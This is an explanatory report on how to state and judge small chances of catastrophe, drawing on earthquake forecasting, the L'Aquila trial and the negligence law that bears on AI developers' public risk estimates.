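# Communicating low-probability catastrophic AI risk: lessons from earthquake forecasting, the L'Aquila trial and the law of misleading statements

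## What makes a small chance of catastrophe hard to state and hard to judge

Some dangers, such as large earthquakes, are very unlikely on any given day but would kill a great many people if they happened. Seismologists cannot say when the next large earthquake will strike a particular town, but they can sometimes tell that the chance has risen, and someone then has to decide what to tell residents. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar task, since they and their scientists state publicly how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe, but they have no past AI catastrophes on which to base their estimates.

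Statements about such dangers can lead to court cases. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) recount in *Forecaster's Dilemma* how an Italian court in 2012 convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, and how the Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. Both fields therefore face two questions. How should experts estimate a small chance of disaster and state it so that people can act sensibly? And who should be held responsible when the statement misleads people, either by alarming or by calming them?

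### Predictions and forecasts

A prediction is a definite statement that an event will happen in a given place, time window and size range, such as "At least a centimetre of rain will fall on this town on Saturday." A forecast gives the probability of such an event. PNSN's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes*, a public page of the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, gives the example of a 60% chance of rain on Saturday, which is also a 40% chance that Saturday stays dry. By Sunday anyone can tell whether the prediction was right. The forecast is more honest because it allows for both outcomes, but for the same reason it is much harder to check.

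Predictions and forecasts need to be precise about place, time and size. The US Geological Survey (USGS) notes in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* that someone who predicts a magnitude-4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days will always be right, because the prediction is so vague. USGS puts the worldwide chance that an earthquake will be followed by a larger one nearby within a week at about 5%. Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, in *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, report a figure above 10%, but for earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, over 60 days and within 100 kilometres. Both figures can be true, but neither means much without its time window and other conditions. Similarly, "a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" means little when the speaker names no date and no threshold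 of harm.

A commission that the Italian civil protection department appointed after the L'Aquila earthquake found that no method of predicting large earthquakes over days or weeks had yet worked (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*). Short-term forecasts do exist, but the probabilities they give can change by orders of magnitude and still stay below 1% a day. Suppose the daily chance of a large earthquake rises from 0.001% to 0.1% over a month. An official could tell residents that the danger is a hundred times what it was last month, or that they are 99.9% safe today. Both statements are accurate, but the first will probably alarm people and the second will probably reassure them.

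### Known frequencies and deep uncertainty

Some probabilities come from counting past cases. A motor insurer does not know which of its customers will crash this year, but it can predict fairly accurately how many will because it has decades of claims. Someone choosing a profession at eighteen has no such record. Nobody knows which trades will exist in thirty years, and advisers disagree about what would drive the change, so they cannot agree on what to count. This is an example of deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a risk or the probabilities to put into it.

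Earthquakes fall somewhere between these cases. Seismologists have long catalogues of small earthquakes and a reliable rule for estimating from them how often large ones occur. Jordan and colleagues note that an active fault system has about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6. The rule gives long-run rates, but seismologists can't use it to tell whether this month's tremors will lead to a larger earthquake.

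Experts disagree about whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is even low. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks in three anonymous rounds, and the experts could revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Part of the gap arises because the panel's definition of catastrophe was much broader than extinction and included a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies."

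In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) separates theories that treat probability as a property of groups from theories that attach it to individual cases. The insurer's figure describes a group. When Barack Obama called the decision to raid Osama bin Laden's compound "a 55/45 situation", he was describing a single case, in which bin Laden either was in the house or wasn't. One way to read such a number is as a personal probability, which is one person's degree of belief given the information they have. Dawid calls individual risk "highly problematic at a deep philosophical level" but still thinks people can make practical use of it. One way to check personal probabilities is to collect many of them and compare them with what happened.

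### Why one outcome settles so little

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so a single case cannot show it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance that a river will flood a town next year, and the river floods it. The forecaster may have been right, because events with a 2% chance happen about once in fifty times. Hess (2025), in *Radar Maxima*, a study from the German weather service, points out that no one can judge a probability strictly right or wrong unless it was 0% or 100%.

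The flood is some evidence for a rival who had said 20% over the forecaster who said 2%, because the rival gave ten times as much probability to what happened. A dry year is much weaker evidence. The forecaster gave it a 98% chance and the rival 80%, so it favours the forecaster's figure by a factor of only about 1.2. Nearly all years are dry, so there is usually little evidence about who is right.

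Now suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 towns on unconnected rivers a 2% chance of flooding. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about two towns should flood, but the number will vary by luck. The table shows the chance of two possible records, depending on how often such floods really happen.

| True frequency of the event | Chance of no event in 100 cases | Chance of five or more events |
|---|---|---|
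| 1% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 13% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 56% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 98% |

Even a hundred scored forecasts reveal only large errors in a stated 2% chance. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance of flooding a hundred times and five or more floods follow, that is a fair reason to doubt the forecaster, since a correct 2% would produce that many only one time in twenty. This test nearly always detects a forecaster whose 2% should have been 10%. It misses one whose 2% should have been 5% almost half the time, and it barely distinguishes 1% from 2%.

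Meteorologists deal with the rarity of extreme events by pooling records from many places. A single German station gets more than 25 millimetres of rain in an hour only about once in four years, so Hess combined records from 399 stations going back to 2010. Seismologists can also pool records across regions. This isn't possible for a worldwide AI catastrophe because there is only one world to observe, and some of the outcomes would leave nobody to score the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts on advanced AI have no track record in predicting it, which makes calibration difficult.

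The public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster and by that disaster alone, which rewards those who always predict disaster, even if their forecasts are worse overall. Lerch and colleagues simulated this effect with 10,000 outcomes. They compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to each of the same forecasts. The extremist's average error was about four times as large over all the outcomes (2.51 against 0.64), but it was smaller among the most extreme 5% (1.16 against 1.35).

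Statisticians' remedy is to score every case with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the lowest average penalty when they state the probability they believe. The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 2%, an honest forecast of 2% has an average penalty of 0.0196, and an alarmist forecast of 20% has one of 0.052. A forecast of "no danger", or 0%, has an average penalty of 0.0200, barely worse than the honest forecast. The logarithmic score is much harsher on that forecast, because its penalty is infinite when something happens that the forecaster had ruled out. Choosing a scoring rule for rare disasters therefore also means choosing how severely to penalize false reassurance.

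### False alarm and false reassurance

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen within the stated window. A false reassurance is a statement that leads people to think a danger is smaller than the evidence suggests. An alarm can be shown to be false only after the window has passed, but a reassurance that the evidence does not support is false as soon as an official gives it, even if no disaster follows.

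An authority has to choose how high the probability of a disaster must be before it warns people, and any threshold will lead to mistakes. Suppose that over 1,000 weeks, a region's weekly chance of a large earthquake is 0.1% in 900 weeks and 2% in the other 100, when small tremors are frequent. About three large earthquakes should occur, two of them in the higher-risk weeks. An authority that warns in every higher-risk week issues 100 warnings, of which about 98 are false alarms, and still misses the third earthquake. Warning every week would miss nothing but produce some 997 false alarms, while never warning would produce no false alarms but miss all three earthquakes. Better science would help by distinguishing higher-risk weeks from lower-risk ones more clearly. But Jordan and colleagues point out that as long as the probability always stays low, the rate of false alarms, the rate of missed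 earthquakes, or both will be high whatever rule the authority adopts. Silence about a danger becomes false reassurance only when people have reason to take the silence, or the soothing words that often come with it, as a sign of safety.

The two errors harm different people. A false alarm harms the people who leave their homes and close their shops. It also harms the authority because, according to Lumen Learning's *Reading*, a course text on earthquake prediction, an unnecessary evacuation makes people less ready to believe the next order. False reassurance harms people who would otherwise have taken precautions, and it can kill them. If 100 officials dismiss a 2% danger and another 100 raise the alarm, about 98 of the first group will look sensible afterwards and about 98 of the second will look foolish. Officials therefore have an incentive to reassure people before a disaster, but after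 one the public judges in favour of those who raised the alarm.

The astrophysicist Steven Shore, who defended the L'Aquila verdict, argues in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (2012) that if nobody can be certain an earthquake will happen, nobody can be certain that it won't, so "nothing to worry about" was never a scientific statement. That seems right. He adds that advising caution in L'Aquila would have done no harm if no earthquake had come. This is plausible for advice to check the exits and keep shoes by the bed, but it isn't true of an evacuation, and it is less plausible for any advice that officials repeat month after month.

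### Four legal questions and three kinds of liability

Four questions recur when someone blames a statement for harm. In common-law countries such as the United States, they belong to the law of negligence, and the injured person must prove each point. Other legal systems phrase them differently.

Everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to avoid injuring other people or damaging their property, and more limited duties for harms such as emotional distress (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). The judge generally decides whether a speaker owed a duty to a particular listener.

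The usual test for carelessness, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, is what a reasonable and prudent person would have done in the same circumstances. A forecaster who estimated a 2% chance of a flood from good evidence and stated it clearly was not careless just because the river then flooded, although a jury looking at photographs of the flood may find that hard to accept.

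A negligence claim depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm. In an example from *Negligence Torts*, a textbook chapter from VCU Libraries, a house painter's bucket mishap gives a car owner a heart attack. The painter probably would not have to pay for the heart attack, because it was not reasonably foreseeable. An unlikely harm can still be foreseeable, even if its probability is only 2%. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and they expect public warnings from AI companies and experts to help plaintiffs show that misuse of AI was foreseeable.

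A statement causes harm through reliance, which means that someone acted differently because of it, for example by staying indoors after an official said it was safe. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which Dawid expresses as a probability above 50%. That threshold applies to the claim, not to the chance of the disaster, so a court can be 90% sure that an official carelessly dismissed a 2% chance of disaster.

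The consequences depend on who brings the case. Under criminal liability, the state prosecutes and the penalty can be prison, as at L'Aquila. Under civil liability, injured people sue for money. Under regulatory liability, a regulator can fine a company for breaking rules that a legislature or agency set in advance, even if nobody has been hurt. The power to act before anyone is hurt matters a good deal for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. As van der Merwe and colleagues observe, the threat of damages therefore stops growing once the possible harm exceeds what the company owns.

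Liability also changes what people are willing to find out and say. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society now depends heavily on them to discover those risks. A developer that never estimates a risk gives plaintiffs no number to quote, but it also leaves the public without an estimate.

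## Earthquake prediction claims and how they were tested, 1975 to 2008

### Haicheng and Tangshan

In the 1970s seismologists hoped to predict earthquakes routinely within a decade, according to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*. They looked for precursors, changes that reliably come before a large earthquake, such as a shift in groundwater or a slight tilting of the land. China ran the largest search, which Premier Zhou Enlai had ordered after two destructive earthquakes in 1966.

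On 4 February 1975, after officials had ordered an evacuation, an earthquake of about magnitude 7 struck Haicheng, in north-east China, and destroyed or badly damaged almost 90% of the city's buildings. USGS's *earthquake research china* calls the prediction "an extraordinary achievement" and estimates that an earthquake there on a freezing evening might ordinarily have caused 100,000 casualties.

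In 2006, researchers who had gained access to Chinese records and witnesses published a less flattering account, which That's Mags' *This Day in History* summarizes. Individual scientists had made short-term predictions, but there was no official one. A burst of foreshocks, the smaller earthquakes that sometimes precede a large one, prompted officials to evacuate. The researchers put the death toll at 2,041, well above the earlier figure of 300, and thought luck had helped to keep it low. Foreshocks are a poor basis for prediction in general because they look like any other small earthquakes until the large one arrives. Few earthquakes lead to a larger one nearby, so a city that evacuated after every tremor would nearly always do so unnecessarily.

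The same national programme gave no official warning before the magnitude 7.8 earthquake at Tangshan in July 1976, which killed about 240,000 people.

### Lima, 1981

Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, studied rock bursts, in which the walls of deep mines suddenly shatter. He believed that the same pattern of small fractures came before both rock bursts and earthquakes. After a magnitude 8.1 earthquake near Lima in October 1974, the aftershocks died down abruptly, and Brady concluded that a much larger earthquake would follow. William Spence, a USGS seismologist, supported him.

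The prediction kept changing, as Hough (2010) recounts in *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction*. In 1977 Brady expected a magnitude 8.4 earthquake in late 1980. By 1978 he expected about magnitude 9.2 in late 1981, and by April 1981 he was predicting a huge foreshock on 28 June and then a still larger earthquake. In Peru, newspapers learned that the Red Cross had asked the United States for 100,000 body bags. By June 1981 property values in Lima had fallen sharply, and one hotel's bookings were about a third of normal.

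The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which the United States had created in 1976 to review such claims, questioned Brady for two days in January 1981. Its members repeatedly asked for equations, and Brady eventually produced a simple one in which a larger earthquake needed a longer build-up. This weakened his case, because by his own account the build-up to a much smaller Californian earthquake in 1971 had lasted about eight years, while the build-up in Peru had so far lasted only seven. The council rejected the prediction, finding nothing "that lends substance to the predicted times, locations, and magnitudes". It did not promise that Lima was safe, because it said nobody could rule out a major earthquake on any given day.

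The verdict did little to calm people in Peru. Spence withdrew his support in June, after an expected foreshock failed to occur. The predicted earthquake did not occur on 28 June, but by then Brady had moved the date to 10 July. He retracted the prediction later that month. John Filson, a USGS official who had flown to Lima to reassure people, worried that if Brady could keep moving the date "he will eventually get a hit".

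Hough mentions no formal penalty for either scientist. Her account also helps explain why the review came so late. In a 1980 letter, Rob Wesson of USGS remarked that nobody had yet attacked the prediction directly, and asked who would want to declare that Peru would have no large earthquake in the next few years. A scientist who rebutted Brady too strongly would also have been making a prediction, and people could have died if it was wrong.

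### New Madrid, 1990

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, gave a 50% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 would strike the New Madrid region of the central United States within two days of 2–3 December 1990. He thought an unusually strong tidal pull from the Moon and Sun would trigger it. Spence, who had once backed Brady, was the lead author of the USGS study of the episode, *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993).

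Browning's theory was easy to check against earlier tidal peaks. The tidal force due in December 1990 was only 0.6% stronger than a peak in 1982 and slightly weaker than one in 1964, and neither of those peaks had brought a significant earthquake. His 50% probability was also far higher than the region's history supported. Seismologists thought the region had about an even chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the next 15 to 30 years. Browning claimed the same chance for a larger earthquake in a five-day window. This implies a probability gain of at least several hundred, where probability gain is the current probability of an event divided by its long-run average probability over the same length of time.

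Many people still took him seriously. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million adding earthquake insurance to their policies, and school closures kept up to 40,000 Missouri pupils at home on 3 December. More than 30 television and radio satellite trucks came to New Madrid, a town of about 3,300 people, but no earthquake followed.

Spence and colleagues blame seismologists in part. The evaluation council first declined to review the prediction because it considered it scientifically insignificant, like most of the roughly 300 it had received since 1977. It published a rebuttal only on 18 October, five months after regional emergency officials had asked for one, and schools continued to announce closures. Scientists had also been telling reporters that nobody could predict earthquakes and that a damaging one was always possible, which many people took to mean that Browning might be right.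 It would have been clearer to say that the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the region in any given two days was about 1 in 60,000, and officials could have said this while still advising people to prepare for earthquakes in general.

Emergency agencies, shops and churches handed out huge numbers of safety leaflets, mostly without mentioning that seismologists rejected Browning's prediction. Spence and colleagues think this omission made him more credible. People seemed calmer to them around Memphis, where the local university included a rebuttal with its leaflets, though they admit this impression is subjective.

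David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, suffered professionally after telling reporters that Browning's record deserved attention. Two newspapers revealed in October 1990 that he had promoted a psychic's earthquake prediction in the 1970s. He resigned as director in December, after Browning's prediction failed, but kept his teaching post. Browning never withdrew the prediction and died the following July.

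### The Parkfield experiment

Well-qualified scientists using good data could also be overconfident. Parkfield, a hamlet on California's San Andreas Fault, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In 1985 two USGS seismologists, William Bakun and Allan Lindh, proposed that the same earthquake was recurring about every 22 years and that the 1934 one had come about ten years early. They expected the next in about 1988 and gave a 95% chance that it would come before 1993. USGS set up instruments around the fault to record it.

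The earthquake came in September 2004, more than eleven years after the window closed, and the instruments picked up no clear precursor. The record that Bakun and Lindh started from is better evidence against the 95% figure than this one failure, which does not prove the figure wrong. The record contained only five intervals between earthquakes, of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Taking all five at face value and assuming that the intervals follow a bell curve gives a 95% range for the next earthquake of 1966 to about 2010, which includes 2004. Bakun and Lindh's much narrower window depended on treating the two irregular intervals as the result of one earthquake that came early. That guess may have been reasonable, but the 95% figure did not allow for the chance that it was wrong.

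USGS's leading prediction experiment still had scientific value. The Scientist's *Earthquake Prediction*, which reports on an outside review of the experiment, describes a disagreement among seismologists. Some wanted more basic research first, while others thought such experiments were the best way to do that research.

### How to test a prediction claim

Most people who claim to predict earthquakes can point to some successes. Browning said he had predicted the Loma Prieta earthquake, which struck the San Francisco area in October 1989. A recording of a talk he gave ten days before it showed that he had said only that there would probably be several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more around the world, and perhaps a volcano or two, at about that time. Roughly 110 earthquakes that large occur each year, so the chance of at least one in any five days is nearly 80%.

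For a fair test, the predictor has to state the place, time window and size range in advance. The tester then counts the hits, false alarms and missed earthquakes. None of these counts is enough alone, because a permanent alarm everywhere would never miss an earthquake. Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, therefore also measures how much of the total area and time the alarms cover. If the alarms cover 10% of that area and time and correctly predict 30% of the earthquakes, the method has an average probability gain of three.

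Vague prediction windows can make a predictor with no skill look impressive. Suppose a country has 36 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more a year, at random times and spread evenly over twelve districts. Someone makes 20 predictions by picking districts and dates at random.

- If a hit requires a magnitude 5 earthquake in the named district within 10 days, each prediction has about an 8% chance of success, so one or two of the 20 should come true.
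- If the window is 30 days and three neighbouring districts also count, the chance rises to 63%, and twelve or thirteen should come true.
- If earthquakes down to magnitude 4.5 count as well, there are about three times as many that could match. The chance is then 96%, and about 19 of the 20 predictions should come true.

In the last case the predictor can advertise a 95% success rate without knowing anything about earthquakes.

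Predictions of real earthquakes are harder to test because earthquakes cluster. A large one sets off aftershocks, and occasionally a larger earthquake follows. Anyone who tends to issue predictions just after an earthquake will therefore do better than someone who picks dates at random. A new method has to beat a simple rule based on clustering before its success is evidence of anything new.

### The VAN signals in Greece

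The longest dispute over a prediction method concerned VAN, named after the initials of three Greek physicists, Panayiotis Varotsos, Kessar Alexopoulos and Konstantine Nomicos. From 1981 they reported that weak electrical signals in the ground came before earthquakes in Greece, and they sent out predictions based on those signals by telegram. The wording was a recurring problem. *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method* objects that the telegrams did not fully specify the predicted earthquakes, so anyone scoring the predictions had to make subjective decisions afterwards.

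Mulargia and Gasperini (1992), in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, showed how much the VAN group's success rate depended on the scoring rules. They scored 29 predictions from 1987 to 1989 under every combination of rules that the group had used. Only one prediction succeeded when a hit had to fall within 11 days and 30 kilometres, but 28 succeeded when the limits were 22 days and 120 kilometres. Under the looser rules, however, 547 earthquakes in under three years were of a suitable size, so chance could easily explain the result. In an earlier simulation, they issued predictions at random times, always for the same place and magnitude, and these did better than VAN's.

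They also found that VAN's predictions matched the earthquakes that came before them better than those that came after, and they concluded that for large earthquakes this link was too strong to be chance. That conclusion looks weaker, because only two of their 80 overlapping comparisons of this kind passed the usual 5% significance test, and chance could also produce that result.

Kagan was more generous to VAN. He used the group's updated rules and compared its number of hits with the number it would have had if the same earthquakes had happened at random times. He then removed foreshocks and aftershocks in two ways, one stricter than the other, and finally tried a rival rule that declared an alarm after every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more.

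| Method and earthquakes counted | Hits | Hits expected by chance | Probability of doing this well by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN, all earthquakes | 7 | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| VAN, lenient removal of clusters | 6 | 2.5 | 3.3% |
| VAN, strict removal of clusters | 3 | 2.1 | 35% |
| Alarm after every earthquake | 7 | 2.2 | 0.4% |

VAN beat chance in the first test, but the simple rule, which used no electrical measurements, beat chance by a wider margin. Kagan had adjusted that rule to get seven hits, so its 0.4% makes it look better than it was, though he noted that VAN's rules had more adjustable parts and that the group had also revised them afterwards. He did not rule out a real connection between the signals and earthquakes, but thought it must be weak if it existed. The seismologist Hiroo Kanamori was more favourable in *A seismologist's view of VAN*. He wrote that the correlation "appears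 significant", perhaps because gas and water moving through the crust produced the signals, and recommended further study.

The predictions also had public effects. *A false alarm based on electrical activity recorded at a VAN-Station* (Drakopoulos and Stavrakakis, 1996) examines one that appeared in the French newspaper *Le Monde* in January 1991 and then spread through the Greek press and television. Varotsos claimed success after a magnitude 6.6 earthquake in northern Greece in 1995. But according to LibreTexts' *A Strange Experience in Greece*, the earthquake was well north of both places he had named and released about 1,000 times as much energy as he had predicted. Nobody died, because foreshocks had already sent people outdoors.

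For a time the group received about 40% of Greece's money for earthquake research, without review by other scientists. Stiros (1997), in *Costs and Benefits of Earthquake Prediction Studies in Greece*, argues that the money would have been poorly spent even if the predictions had succeeded. Earthquakes had killed fewer than ten people a year in Greece over the previous four decades, and finding and strengthening weak buildings would save more lives.

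Greek law makes an official committee responsible for vetting predictions and advising the government. According to *Comment on "The Prediction of Two Large Earthquakes in Greece"*, the group never submitted to this committee any of the predictions it claimed as successes in 2008. Despite the dispute, Sarlis, Skordas and Varotsos (2025) were still reporting advances in the method.

### Whether earthquakes can be predicted at all

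By the late 1990s some seismologists had concluded that trying to predict earthquakes was a mistake. Geller, Jackson, Kagan and Mulargia stated their position in the title of their 1997 paper, *Earthquakes cannot be predicted*. Kagan and Mulargia had both tested VAN. In a separate review, *Earthquake Prediction* (1997), Geller found no obvious successes in more than 100 years of research. In a 1999 online debate held by *Nature*, one geophysicist called prediction "the alchemy of our times" (New Statesman, 2001).

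Geller and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one, and that whether it does depends on details of the rock deep underground that are too fine to measure. If so, even better instruments could not distinguish the start of a large earthquake from the start of a small one.

Their opponents thought this went too far. In an exchange in *Science* that included *Response* (Jackson and Kagan, 1997), critics urged researchers to keep studying how faults prepare to rupture and to keep testing prediction claims statistically. *Rethinking Earthquake Prediction* disputes the assumption that the Earth's crust is always on the edge of chaotic behaviour. It also argues against limiting "prediction" to warnings hours to weeks ahead, since longer-term warnings can be useful too.

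Geller's side had the better evidence about existing methods, since claims of breakthroughs had repeatedly failed under scrutiny. Its theoretical claim that prediction is impossible was less secure, because the failure of known methods cannot show that every future method will fail. Either way, an official deciding whether to evacuate a town had no reliable method of prediction.

The danger of an earthquake can change from week to week even if nobody can predict one. Kagan (1997) points out in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?* that seismologists can use clustering to estimate the rate of future earthquakes. Seismologists later developed this idea in short-term probability models. A seismologist could therefore reject a prediction and still tell residents that recent tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake. Officials near L'Aquila faced that task in 2009, when the technician Giampaolo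 Giuliani was claiming to predict earthquakes from radon gas.

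## The L'Aquila tremors and the meeting of 31 March 2009

### The swarm and the radon alarms

L'Aquila, a city in the mountains of central Italy, has a long history of earthquakes, including one that largely destroyed it in 1703. In 2008 small tremors began nearby and continued into 2009. Seismologists call a series of shocks with no obvious main one a swarm. Accounts date the start of this swarm anywhere from June to December 2008, partly because they cover different areas. A document from the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of the Italian parliament, lists 179 shocks between 14 December and 31 March, of which residents felt 41. Many buildings cracked and schools often closed as a precaution, according to *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019).

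Giuliani worked at a physics laboratory under the nearby Gran Sasso mountain. In his own time he measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, and he believed a rise in radon meant an earthquake was close. On 12 March an aide told Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, that "that fool" was again expecting a devastating earthquake that night and that people in L'Aquila were extremely anxious. Bertolaso replied that he would report Giuliani for raising a false alarm, according to a wiretap transcript in l'Unità (2010). No large earthquake came that night. At the end of March Giuliani raised another alarm, for the town of Sulmona, about 50 kilometres away, and again nothing followed. The authorities reported him to the police, and he had to take his findings off the internet.

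Officials had good reason to reject Giuliani's method, which he had not put through scientific review. The earthquake struck a week later than his Sulmona alarm had predicted, and in a different place. But refuting him did not tell residents how much the tremors had raised the danger.

### The telephone call of 30 March

On the morning of 30 March, the region's civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks. At 15:38 that day, a magnitude 4.1 shock, the largest of the swarm so far, damaged a school so badly that it had to close. The mayor, Massimo Cialente, asked the national government to declare a state of emergency.

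Bertolaso telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for civil protection. Prosecutors in Florence were tapping his calls for an unrelated inquiry into public works, and the news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that a transcript of this one reached the L'Aquila trial in January 2012. He told Stati that her staff must never write that no more earthquakes would happen, which he called "bullshit". He then said he was sending the country's best earthquake scientists to L'Aquila the next day "to shut up any imbecile" and to calm people down, and described this as "more of a media move". But he also said the scientists would say that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy, "and therefore there will never be the big one".

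The department's press release gave a different purpose, to provide residents with all the information scientists had about the tremors. The letter to the experts called for a careful examination of the scientific and civil protection issues. These purposes need not conflict, since honest information can calm people when the evidence is reassuring. But Bertolaso had chosen the conclusion before the experts met.

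### An interview minutes before the meeting

The experts belonged to, or advised, the Major Risks Commission, which gives scientific advice to the Civil Protection Department. Only four of its 21 members attended: the volcanologist Franco Barberi, the commission's deputy chair; Enzo Boschi, president of the national institute of geophysics and volcanology; the seismologist Claudio Eva; and the engineer Gian Michele Calvi. Two other specialists, Giulio Selvaggi and Mauro Dolce, also attended, as did Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy for technical operations.

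Outside the building, De Bernardinis gave an interview to a local television station, TV Uno. He called the swarm normal for the area and said there was no danger. He said the scientific community kept confirming to him that the situation was favourable because the tremors were continuously releasing energy. He also asked people to remain alert and prepared, though few remembered this. When the interviewer suggested a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano.

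Accounts differ about when De Bernardinis said this, but the evidence that he said it before the meeting is much stronger. In the full transcript of the interview, which the trial judge, Marco Billi, reproduced in his 2012 judgment, De Bernardinis says that "today" the experts will try to understand the swarm and that the scientists will now assess it. A press officer who had accompanied him also testified that the interview came before the meeting. Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial for Manslaughter for Bad Quake Prediction* instead places the statement at a press conference after the meeting, and The Conversation's *L'Aquila earthquake scientists freed but political lessons remain* also places it afterwards.

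The confusion is understandable because De Bernardinis gave a second television interview after the meeting, and local media broadcast the first one afterwards too. In the second interview, he talked mostly about buildings and did not repeat the claim about energy. According to *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication*, at least two television stations and a newspaper reported the content of the first interview the next morning as though the scientists themselves had announced it.

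De Bernardinis spoke before the meeting, so his statement cannot have been a summary, fair or careless, of what the experts told him there. This matters for deciding who misled the public. The scientists may still have had a responsibility to correct him once they knew what he had said, but failing to correct him is different from giving him bad advice in the meeting.

### What the experts said, and who wrote it down

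The meeting began at 18:30 and lasted about an hour. Nobody made a full recording, but Lorella Salvatori, a geologist at the Civil Protection Department, took notes by hand and typed them up the next day. She gave a copy to De Bernardinis and emailed one to Dolce, and neither reported any mistakes. The participants signed the official minutes only on the afternoon of 6 April, hours after the earthquake. Boschi later called the minutes irrelevant for that reason, Blitz Quotidiano reported. Salvatori's notes are better evidence because she wrote them before the earthquake.

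| Source | Date | On a strong earthquake | On energy release |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bernardinis's first interview | 31 March, before the meeting | There is no danger | It makes the situation favourable |
| Salvatori's notes | 31 March, typed on 1 April | Improbable soon, but possible | Barberi asks about it and gets no direct answer |
| Barberi's television interview | 31 March, after the meeting | Swarms rarely lead to one, but it is possible | No mention |
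| Official minutes | 6 April, after the earthquake | Improbable soon, but possible | No mention |

Boschi told the meeting that an earthquake like the one in 1703 was improbable in the short term, although he could not rule it out absolutely. Eva said nobody could promise there would be no earthquakes, because L'Aquila was in a seismic area. Barberi saw no reason to treat a series of small shocks as a precursor of a large one. He added that a large earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was to strengthen buildings.

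According to Salvatori's notes, Barberi also said he had heard the head of the Civil Protection Department tell the press that frequent tremors release energy and make a strong shock less likely, and he asked his colleagues what they thought. The head was Bertolaso, but Koketsu and Oki write in *Sentenced scientists* that Barberi was referring to the deputy head. They interpret his question as a sign that he was worried about misleading the public. That is possible, but nobody rejects the theory in Salvatori's notes. Eva replied only that he worried more about earthquakes that come without such tremors.

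Stati testified that more or less everyone had said the small shocks were releasing energy, but Salvatori testified that nobody used the phrase again after Barberi's question. Salvatori's account seems more reliable because she had notes, though she was a defence witness and worked for the department. Stati had heard the theory from Bertolaso only the day before and may have confused the two conversations.

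Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist from the neighbouring region of Molise, sat in on the meeting. He recalled the experts saying that later shocks would probably stay around magnitude 4. Afterwards he telephoned his manager to object. He argued that a week earlier the experts could have said the same about magnitude 2.8, the maximum until then, and the shock of 30 March would have proved them wrong within days. He asked how they knew that a magnitude 5 would not come the following week. His manager confirmed the call to investigators.

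Del Pinto had identified the main weakness in the discussion. The experts gave a sound answer about whether anyone could predict an earthquake from the swarm, but they said much less about a forecast, meaning how far the swarm had raised the probability of a large earthquake. It is reasonable to call a signal that usually leads to nothing "not a precursor", but a listener could easily take the phrase to mean that the tremors had not changed the danger.

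Calvi's remarks about damage caused a similar problem. The *Memoria del P.M* of the Procura della Repubblica di L'Aquila, the local prosecutors' office, quotes the official minutes, in which Calvi said that the tremors had shaken the ground sharply but moved it only a few millimetres, so they were unlikely to damage the structure of buildings. This was plausible as a description of the tremors so far. But an official from the prefecture, the national government's local office, testified that he took a similar remark about falling cornices to describe future shocks. After the meeting, Cialente told a television reporter that there should be absolutely no risk to structures.

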